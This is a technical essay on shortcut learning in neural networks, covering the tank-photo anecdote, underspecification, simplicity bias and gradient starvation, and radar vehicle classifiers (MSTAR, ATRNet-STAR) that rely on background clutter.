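Dreyfus and Dreyfus also made a much stronger claim, that a network must share the human brain's "size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization" to share people's sense of what is an appropriate generalisation. The tank story doesn't support this. If the army had photographed both tanks and empty woods in both kinds of weather, the brightness rule would have got half the training photographs wrong, and training would have moved the same network away from that rule without the network having to become more like a brain.

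Human students can also pass a test in a way the examiner didn't intend, even though they and the examiner have the same kind of brain and much the same upbringing. Geirhos and colleagues describe students who learn a textbook by rote and do well in multiple-choice exams without understanding the subject.

Classifiers also provide some evidence that scale and experience can bring a network's answers much closer to people's, without any attempt to copy the brain or the way children learn. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested two kinds of network on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. A standard network called ResNet-50 classified 25.9% of them correctly. BiT, a larger network of the same family that had first trained on a much bigger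 collection of images, classified 52.0% correctly. Random guessing would get less than 1% right.

The scores don't show which features BiT used, and 52% is still poor for images that people can recognise. So a weaker version of the claim still stands, which is that a learner needs some bias that leads it to the same rule as people in the cases that matter, and resembling people would be one way to get it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that networks might master chess, where human needs and social habits matter little. Networks have since done so, but the rules of chess determine who has won, so this success is little evidence that a network can share a human sense of similarity.

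### Equal scores, different networks

Dreyfus and Dreyfus's more important observation turned out to be that a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of training cases don't determine them. Two networks could agree on every training case and still give completely different answers to new ones, depending on details such as their starting weights. Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw little reason to trust any one network if no two generalised alike.

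D'Amour and colleagues studied a version of this problem that they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with a structural failure, in which using the accidental cue improves the test score, so all successful training runs should produce classifiers with the same defect. When the intended feature is sufficient by itself, as in the tank story, a classifier that uses it and one that uses the cue can score equally well, and arbitrary details of the training may determine which one results.

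Their simplest example has only two adjustable numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. At first, infections grow at a daily rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so we can estimate only this difference from early data. For example, $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ both give 0.1 and fit the early cases equally well. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and only about 1.5% with the second.

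D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as a network's starting weights. On ImageNet's standard test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the experimenters heavily pixelated the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images had no clear correlation with its score on the pixelated ones, so choosing the copy with the best test score would not have reliably found the one that did best on pixelated images.

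The experiment shows that equal test scores can hide real differences, but it doesn't show that some copies learned the intended rule while others learned a shortcut. All of them did badly on pixelated images, and their shared 56-point fall was far larger than the differences between them. The seed explains only those differences. Training a network several times can therefore reveal that the data didn't fully determine what it learned, but agreement between the copies doesn't show that they learned the intended rule. If the tank network's bias had strongly favoured brightness, 50 copies would all have learned it and agreed with one another.

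These networks are old, but later researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

A larger effect appears in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a language model that transcribes speech six times, with a different random seed each time, using 460 hours of clear recordings. On held-out recordings from the same source, the percentage of words the six versions got wrong varied by 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the version with the best held-out score did worst. All six started from identical weights, so the differences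 arose during training. A model with four times as many weights in its language component showed the same pattern across three seeds, with a smaller range of 2.66 points on Common Voice.

More data helped in some conditions. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequally the versions treated different groups of speakers, and compared the effect of the seed with that of deliberately changing how strongly the model compressed the audio. The seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of recordings, but in only 6 with 960 hours, which included more varied recordings. However, variation between seeds grew when the training data increased from 100 to 460 hours of the same clear kind of speech, and when the model went through the 460 hours three times instead of once. The study used only six seeds and one family of models, so it can't establish how much data would be enough,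 but its results suggest that adding more of the same data is not a dependable remedy.

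## Why would a network learn brightness and not tanks?

If every photograph of a tank is dull and every other photograph is bright, brightness and the presence of a tank predict the labels equally well, so which one the network learns depends on the network and how it trains. Nearly all networks train by gradient descent, which at each step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A weight attached to a strong signal has a large effect on the loss, so it grows quickly. In a photograph of a tank in a wood, brightness is probably a much stronger signal than the tank.

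### Two signals, one strong and one weak

Suppose we reduce each photograph to two numbers, a brightness signal and a tank signal. The label $y$ is $+1$ if there is a tank and $-1$ if there isn't. The brightness signal is $3y$, so it is $+3$ for a dull photograph and $-3$ for a bright one. The tank signal is only $y$, because the tank is small and partly hidden. Either signal alone predicts the label perfectly.

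A linear classifier multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "tank" if the score is positive. The margin $m$ is the label times the score, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the classifier is confidently right. A common loss function for this task is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is the two-class form of a loss called cross-entropy. With this loss, each photograph changes each weight by

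$$\text{step size} \times \text{label} \times \text{signal} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The last factor is how strongly the photograph changes the weights. It starts at one half, when all weights are zero, and shrinks towards zero as the network's predicted probability for the correct answer approaches one.

The label times the signal is 3 for brightness and 1 for the tank in every photograph, so the brightness weight always grows three times as fast. If the weights start from zero and the step size is 0.1, they are 0.15 and 0.05 after one step, 0.26 and 0.09 after two, and 0.35 and 0.12 after three. At any later time they are $3c$ and $c$ for some number $c$, and the score is

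$$3c \times 3y + c \times y = 10cy.$$

Brightness supplies nine tenths of the score. Because its signal is three times as strong as the tank signal, it also gets three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much.

| New photographs | Label × score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness goes with the label, as in training | $9c + c = 10c$ | 100% |
| Brightness reversed | $-9c + c = -8c$ | 0% |
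| Brightness random | $10c$ or $-8c$, equally often | 50% |
| Every photograph of medium brightness (signal 0) | $c$ | 100% |

The last row shows that the classifier did learn something about tanks. Its tank weight has the right sign and gives the right answer when brightness doesn't interfere, but it is too small to overcome a misleading brightness signal.

The result also depends on the scale chosen for each signal. Dividing brightness by ten would reduce its signal to $0.3y$ and its share of the score to about 8%, so reversing it would do no harm. The Laplacian step in the Philco project went further and removed any uniform change in brightness before the image reached the classifier.

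### A few tanks in sunshine

Now suppose that brightness predicts the wrong label in 5 of every 100 training photographs. The presence or absence of a tank still matches every label, so a classifier that relied only on tanks would make no mistakes.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the proportions of the weights converge to those of the largest-margin solution. Among all weights of the same overall size, this solution makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible.

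For the original photographs, the largest-margin brightness and tank weights are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the weights had their final proportions from the first step of training. With exceptions included, and with $w_b$ and $w_t$ as the brightness and tank weights, the margin is $3w_b + w_t$ on an ordinary photograph and $-3w_b + w_t$ on an exception. A positive brightness weight lowers the margin on the exceptions, and a negative one lowers it on the ordinary photographs, so the largest-margin solution sets the brightness weight to zero and uses only the tank signal. This would be the solution even with a single exception in a million photographs.

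Training takes a very long time to get there. With 5% exceptions and the same step size, the contributions to the score of an ordinary photograph change roughly as follows:

| Steps | From brightness | From the tank | Brightness's share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% | wrong |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 87% | wrong |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 68% | wrong |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 30% | right |
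| 10,000 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 20% | right |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 10.7 | 12% | right |

At first the 95 ordinary photographs dominate, and the brightness weight grows almost as fast as before. The exceptions then have the largest effect on the weights, because the classifier gets them wrong. Together they raise the tank weight and eventually lower the brightness weight. After about 230 steps, the tank signal contributes more than brightness, and the classifier gets every training photograph right. With fewer exceptions, this would take longer.

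Even then, the remaining dependence on brightness can cause errors. Suppose that a well-hidden tank in sunshine gives only a third of the usual tank signal. After 1,000 steps, the tank adds 1.2 to the score and brightness subtracts 1.5, so the classifier misses the tank. After 10,000 steps, the tank adds 2.0 and brightness still subtracts 1.5, so the classifier finds it.

This slowness is general. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that with a fixed step size the distance from the largest-margin solution shrinks only as fast as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. For linear classifiers with a closely related loss, they proved that taking much larger steps late in training speeds this up considerably. Practical training runs usually stop long before the limit, so someone whose data contain only a few exceptions can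 rely little on a theorem about the limit.

### Simplicity bias

A deep network has to construct a tank signal from pixels, which is harder than adding up their brightness. Ordinary training tends to find simple rules, and researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Many of them had seen it as a reason networks generalise well, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examines the harm it can do.

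To measure simplicity precisely, the researchers built artificial data with 50 features. One feature was linear, so a single cut-off separated the classes. In each of the others, the classes alternated across five bands, so a rule using that feature needed four boundaries. Each feature alone predicted the label perfectly. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled one feature's values among the examples and checked whether the network's answers changed.

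Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the other features had no effect on their answers, even with 249 banded features and one linear one. When the experimenters removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy.

They found the same behaviour in a set of images made by placing one picture above another. One class combined a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a one with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, got 95.4% right when trained on the vehicles alone. This is quite close to the tank story, although a digit is a much cleaner cue than the weather.

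The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less reliable. In another experiment, a rule based on the linear feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while a rule based on any one of the other features, which now had seven bands, could still classify them all. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on held-out examples, and their scores fell to about 50% when the experimenters shuffled the linear feature. The shortcut lowered accuracy even on data from the same source as the training data, and a search over several training settings did not remove it.

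On the training examples, the same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9%. The linear feature could explain only about 95% of those answers, so the networks had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. That would explain why the exceptions didn't lead them to a better rule, since once a network has memorised an exception, further training on it barely changes the weights.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many columns of random noise. Training made the weights on the linear feature much larger and left those on the three-band feature close to their starting values. Shah and colleagues could only conjecture that the same thing happens widely in real data, because nobody has a general way to count the boundaries that a feature like "contains a tank" requires.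 Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined features more generally for networks of this kind and found the same bias.

### Gradient starvation

These experiments show which feature a network tends to use, but they don't explain why learning one feature should prevent it from learning another. In the two-signal example, brightness soon makes the classifier confidently right, which shrinks the push that would otherwise increase the tank weight. After 100 steps without exceptions, the margin is about 4.6, and each photograph's push has fallen from one half to about one hundredth. The tank weight is then about 0.46, but it would have reached about 2.2 in the same time if brightness had been missing from the data.

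*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a case where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, then gave it a formal definition. They measured the strength $s$ of each feature in the data and the trained network's final response $z^*$ to it. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the response to the second. They proved that for two overlapping features, with feature 1 the stronger,

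$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0.$$

The proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. This is a good approximation for some extremely wide networks but not for most practical ones.

They also demonstrated the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the experimenters moved the crescents slightly so that a straight line could just fit between them, the network used only horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training and several standard adjustments to the method did not bring back the curve.

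In a larger test, Pezeshki and colleagues used Colored-MNIST. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so even reading every digit correctly would score only 75%. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and only 10% in the test data. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The same kind of network scored 73.0% when trained and tested on grey images. Adding a penalty to the loss, designed to counter starvation, raised the test score on coloured images to 68.4%, so the coloured training images contained enough information about shape.

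This test is weaker evidence of a bias in training than it looks. Colour matched the training labels about 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so any good statistician who saw only those data would also have relied mainly on colour. The crescents and the experiments by Shah and colleagues are better evidence, because the features the networks neglected were at least as reliable as the one they relied on.

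Starvation isn't always harmful. If the strong feature also works where the network will be used, neglecting weaker ones can keep the network from learning accidental details. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with an imagined chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can get every position in the book right by following the arrows. In their view, the problem is that the network then gets no training signal to learn chess, not that it learns the arrows.

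### Predictive features and available features

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Colored-MNIST mixes these two properties, and the researchers pointed out that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation also combines them.

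Their artificial data had an intended feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more reliable. They hid both in lists of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a large factor. Since the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. They therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best classifier did, on a scale from $-1$ to $+1$, where zero meant no excess reliance.

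When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive, and in one such case the excess reliance was 0.53. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and in networks with nonlinear units, whose output isn't proportional to their input.

Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased, and proved that a linear network has no bias towards available features by their theoretical measure. The measure compares how much a small change in each feature's availability alters the pattern of the network's answers. Neither change alters a linear network's pattern, so the two features come out equal. This is consistent with the two-signal example, in which a linear classifier took nine tenths of its score from brightness, because the measure does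 not compare the features' shares of the score. Their own formula for a linear network's output would also give those two signals weights of 3 to 1.

The experiments also differ from the example because both of their signals were sometimes wrong. A linear classifier trained on such data usually has one best set of weights, and doubling a signal halves its best weight without changing the answers. When both signals are perfect, many different sets of weights classify everything correctly, and the strength of the signals determines which set training reaches. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that linear classifiers are safe from the tank problem.

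Hermann and colleagues derived a simple rule for a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is biased towards the feature with the larger value of $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ increases with its predictivity. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, $\mu$ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less reliable feature needs to be only about 1.24 times as available to have the advantage. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the derivation uses several approximations, including an extremely wide network.

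A feature in an image is more available when it covers more pixels. The same researchers drew a circle and a square on each image and used the colour of each to indicate the label. A standard network, ResNet-18, relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. They then used photographs of birds pasted onto different backgrounds, with the species group as the label. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy fell sharply on photographs in which the bird and background indicated different labels, much further than the best classifier's would have. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, improved accuracy. Weather affects nearly every pixel of a photograph, while a camouflaged tank covers few, which is a plausible reason for a network to learn the weather.

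A shortcut can be as small as one pixel, however. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Within each class, they changed the same pixel to the same colour. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images classified 94.01% of unaltered test images correctly, but one trained on the altered images classified only 15.56% correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The objects were still recognisable, since a network trained on the original images classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly.

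Wu and colleagues' result shows that a tiny cue can be highly available if it is simple and constant. It doesn't show how often accidental cues this small cause trouble, because they chose each pixel's position and colour to stand out as consistently as possible. They also report that a network already trained on the original images came to rely on the shortcut after further training on the altered ones. A head start for the shortcut can't fully explain this, because that network began with features that worked. Their explanation is that gradient descent tends to settle on a solution close to its starting point. Consistent with this, networks trained on the altered images changed their weights less before reaching 90% training accuracy.

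### When the intended rule is learned late

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a theorem about this competition during training without treating the network as linear. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or, or XOR. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third number is a simple cue that agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

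They trained a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Every batch was new, so the network couldn't improve its score by memorising. The proof divides training into stages:

1. In a very short opening stage, the signs of the network's weights come into line with the cue.
2. The network's weight on the cue then grows exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but from a much smaller start.
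3. The cue now gives confident, correct answers on nearly all examples. Their push shrinks, and the XOR feature almost stops growing.

When the correlation is as strong as the theorem requires, then as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it disagrees. This happens even with about as many training examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

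A "maximally strong" correlation here is one where the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows. This doesn't translate into a percentage for any real collection of photographs. The theorem also describes the network after a particular amount of training, not after unlimited training. It covers only two-layer networks, inputs made up of $+1$s and $-1$s, and one cue competing with one intended rule.

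The outcome can be different if the share of exceptions stays fixed. The early stages are the same, so the network still learns the cue first. But in simulations with 100 numbers per input and enough exceptions, the weight on the cue stopped growing and then fell, and some units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both the ordinary examples and the exceptions correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof of this, only a calculation for one idealised unit. In that calculation, the XOR feature grows at a rate of

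$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The intended feature grows at a rate of about 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1%, and 0.014 with 0.1%. Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 0.1% therefore slows its growth by a factor of almost 30 but doesn't stop it.

This result is more hopeful than Shah and colleagues' experiment, where the networks ignored the better features even though the simple one failed on 5% of examples. Memorisation may account for part of the difference. Their networks saw the same training examples repeatedly and could memorise the exceptions, while the XOR network was always given new ones that it could still get wrong. Most practical training also repeats its examples, so a few photos of tanks in sunshine might not be enough to teach a large network to recognise tanks.

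Even when the simulated network learned XOR, some of its units still responded mainly to the cue, while others responded mainly to the intended feature. A network that depends partly on brightness may therefore also contain units that detect tanks, as some repair methods assume.

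## Do real vehicle classifiers look at the vehicle?

The closest documented counterpart to the tank story comes from radar. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public set of radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, two of them tanks. US military research organisations collected the images in the 1990s, and neural networks now classify about 99% of the standard test images correctly. But Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on the same images with the vehicles blanked out, and it still got 73.3% right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

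The ground in these images is therefore correlated with the label, as the weather was in the story. It is harder to tell whether a network trained on whole images relies on the ground.

### Target, shadow and clutter

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from radio echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies and records the echoes at many points along its path. A computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives much finer detail than the real antenna could. The brightness of each pixel shows how strongly that patch of the scene reflected the pulses back.

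An MSTAR image has three regions. The target is the vehicle, which is usually bright. The shadow is the dark area behind it, where the vehicle blocks the pulses. Clutter is the return from the ground around the vehicle. According to *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition*, the shadow carries information about the vehicle's outline, although the shadow's shape changes with the viewing angle. The images are 128 pixels square, and the vehicles are roughly 40 by 40 pixels, or about a tenth of the image, according to Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*.

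In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images from a radar pointed 17° below the horizontal and is then tested on 3,203 images taken at 15°. The ground looks much the same in both sets. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds that although all the sites were flat grassland, the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the echo. ("ATR" stands for automatic target recognition.) A network can therefore use the grass to tell which vehicle was parked on it. Shaya points out that the relevant details of the collection are not public, so nobody outside the project can check exactly how the backgrounds came to match the vehicles.

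Radar researchers have known about the problem for two decades. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), lists this correlation in clutter first among MSTAR's flaws, but also describes MSTAR as the field's standard benchmark.

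### Training without the vehicle

The simplest control is to remove the vehicle from every image, train a network on what remains, and measure its accuracy. Shaya, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) did this in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* and reported over 40%.

Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt-Small, a more modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs. With a central square 64 pixels wide blanked out, accuracy was 74.9%, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. A square 96 pixels wide left only a 16-pixel frame of ground around the edge, and accuracy was still 73.3%. Since the larger square made so little difference, the network can't have depended much on parts of the vehicle or its shadow that showed around the smaller one. A small network trained from scratch scored 80.6% on whole images and 61.8% on the same frame.

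These networks were trained and tested on blanked images, so the blank square was not a new kind of input. The control shows that the clutter contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. It doesn't show that a network uses this information when the vehicle is also visible. Similarly, sorting the Army's photographs by brightness would not have proved that the tank network sorted them that way.

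The vehicle alone is also enough to classify the images. Heiligers and Huizing, whose 2018 work Shaya summarises, traced the outline of each vehicle, removed everything else, and reported 97.2% accuracy. Shaya obtained 98.5% by keeping only the central 64-pixel square, a less strict test because a 40-pixel vehicle fills only about 40% of that square. MSTAR is therefore similar to the stars and moons, where a classifier could use either shape or location to solve the task.

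A network can identify most of the vehicles in MSTAR from the background alone. Shaya's networks also did slightly better on whole images than on the central squares. Dong and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they left more of the background in the images, but their claim that background features cannot help recognition can't be right for MSTAR.

### Altering the images after training

A second kind of control uses a network trained on whole images and changes only the test images. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network based on AlexNet, an older design for photographs, then blacked out every combination of regions in the MSTAR test images.

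| Visible regions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Target, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Target only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle. This is more direct evidence than the first control, because the network could have learned to use the vehicle during training. But its training images had no large black areas, so the drop from 98% to 33% may be due partly to the unfamiliar look of the images and partly to the loss of a useful cue. The effect of the unfamiliar look is unknown but could be large, since networks trained on vehicles alone score about 97% on such images and this one scored 34%. Belloni and colleagues suggest that hiding the shadow may have done the least harm because the shadow is already dark, so blacking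 it out changes the image least.

The averages also hide large differences between vehicles. The network recognised 70% of the BTR70 personnel carriers from clutter alone and only 6% from the vehicle alone. For the ZSU anti-aircraft gun, the figures were 4% from clutter and 99% from the vehicle. The network also labelled 97% of the ZIL trucks correctly from clutter alone, but this may not be evidence of a shortcut. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may simply label an image "ZIL" when the classification is uncertain, in which case it would get nearly every ZIL right whatever the experimenters hid.

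Replacing the clutter with other real clutter makes a less artificial picture. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for five of the ten vehicles, using radar images of places such as grass fields, roads, car parks and small buildings. Four networks trained on the original images scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the original test. With new backgrounds, three of them scored between 54% and 55%, and the fourth scored 38.6%. Guessing would score 20% with these five vehicles, compared with 10% with all ten.

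The same kinds of network recovered to between 87% and 98% when they trained with varied backgrounds, even though the test used different ones, so the vehicles were still recognisable after the swap. But reliance on grass may not explain all of the original fall. A bright building beside a vehicle might confuse a network that had learned to recognise vehicles but had never had to ignore buildings.

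Geng and colleagues also describe a case very similar to the tank story. MSTAR's website offers raw radar data and JPEGs meant for display, and many researchers have used the JPEGs instead of the raw data. In the JPEGs taken at 30°, the ground around the BRDM2, an armoured vehicle, is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer. A network trained and tested on JPEGs averaged 97.2% accuracy, but the same network's accuracy fell to 65.3% on new test images made from the raw data with balanced contrast. When the researchers used balanced images for training too, accuracy averaged 88.5%. They concluded that the first network had probably learned to associate brighter pictures with the BRDM2. The evidence is indirect, because changing the contrast also changes how the vehicles look, but the explanation fits the results well.

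### Dividing the credit

Researchers have also used saliency maps, like the one that exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs, with conflicting results. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing used a method called Grad-CAM and found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), which used Grad-CAM and two other methods, disputes the claim that MSTAR networks rely on clutter. Both could be right about the networks they tested. Saliency maps also score small areas, so someone still has to judge how much a whole region contributed.

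Li and colleagues measured whole regions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. One adds the members in some order and records how much each improves the result on joining. The Shapley value is a member's average contribution over all possible orders. In symbols, the value of region $i$ is

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

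where $N$ is the set of all regions, $S$ is a set of regions already visible, and $v(S)$ is the network's score when it sees only those.

The scores from Belloni and colleagues are enough for an example, if we assume that their network would get 10% right on completely blank images. Clutter can join in six orders:

- In two orders it comes first and raises the score from 10 to 23, a gain of 13.
- In one it comes after the target alone and raises the score from 34 to 65, a gain of 31.
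- In one it comes after the shadow alone and raises the score from 16 to 27, a gain of 11.
- In the other two it comes last and raises the score from 33 to 98, a gain of 65.

Clutter's average contribution is $(13+13+31+11+65+65)/6 = 33$ points. The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the target and 13.5 for the shadow. The three add up to 88 points, the full rise from 10% to 98%, and clutter accounts for 37.5% of it. Assuming 0% or 20% accuracy on blank images, instead of 10%, would change clutter's share by less than one percentage point.

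Li and colleagues used the network's internal score for the correct vehicle instead of its accuracy, and covered the hidden regions with faint random noise instead of black. They tested eight networks, averaging five runs for each. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and more than the vehicle in four of the networks. The network with the highest MSTAR test accuracy, ConvNeXt-Tiny at 98.2%, also depended most on clutter by this measure, with 49.7% of the credit going to clutter and 27.4% to the vehicle.

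Early in one training run of a small radar network, the share of the network's score attributed to clutter rose, which is consistent with networks learning an easy cue first. For the four vehicles that stood out least from the ground, the vehicle's contribution to the score was negative, meaning that covering it with noise would, on average, have made the correct answer more likely.

The researchers then looked for the property of the clutter that mattered. They calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio,

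$$\text{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{average brightness of the target}}{\text{average brightness of the clutter}},$$

and found that each vehicle type had a typical ratio that was nearly the same in the training and test images. When they rescaled the clutter so that all vehicle types had similar ratios, between 11 and 14 decibels, clutter received less credit. At those ratios the vehicle is about 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground. Relative brightness was therefore part of the cue. The larger networks still used the clutter, though, and Li and colleagues attribute this to its texture, which the rescaling left intact.

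Shapley values don't avoid the problem of unfamiliar images, because they also depend on a network's response to pictures with parts missing. Some of the credit given to clutter may be justified, though. Belloni and colleagues point out that pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the ground, leaving traces of the vehicle's shape in the area around it. Such traces seem less likely to explain why Shaya's networks did so well with only the edge of the image.

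### A newer dataset

ATRNet-STAR is a much larger set of radar images, designed partly to avoid MSTAR's link between vehicles and background. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, five kinds of scene and four viewing angles. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small on several versions of its images, again with three seeds for each. One version contained only the position of the blank square, with no radar image, to check whether a vehicle's type could be predicted from its placement.

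| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the blank square | not tested | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The results varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. In the ordinary test, where the same scenes appear in training, 63.3% is about 25 times what guessing would get, compared with about seven times for MSTAR. The two datasets have different numbers of classes and the blank squares were different sizes, so the comparison doesn't prove that the newer dataset is worse, but there is no sign that collecting images in several scenes removed the shortcut.

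The way the ordinary test divides the images may contribute. Shaya warns that pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. The official split is random, with 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. A network might therefore recognise a particular patch of ground it saw in training, as well as the kind of ground on which a vehicle tends to appear.

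ATRNet-STAR's main advantage is that it tests networks on scenes absent from training. The networks trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, then were tested on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. Hiding most of the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, and it improved in all three, so the background had caused some of the errors.

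But the improvement is only 8 points, compared with a fall of 74. Even the networks shown mainly the vehicle dropped from 94.7% to 30.8%. Their images still contained a lot of ground, since a typical vehicle's bounding box covers about a third of the 80-pixel square that Shaya kept. The training set was also fairly small, and the bare-soil images included only 11 of the 40 vehicle types. The experiment shows that the background lowers accuracy in new scenes, but it leaves most of the fall unexplained.

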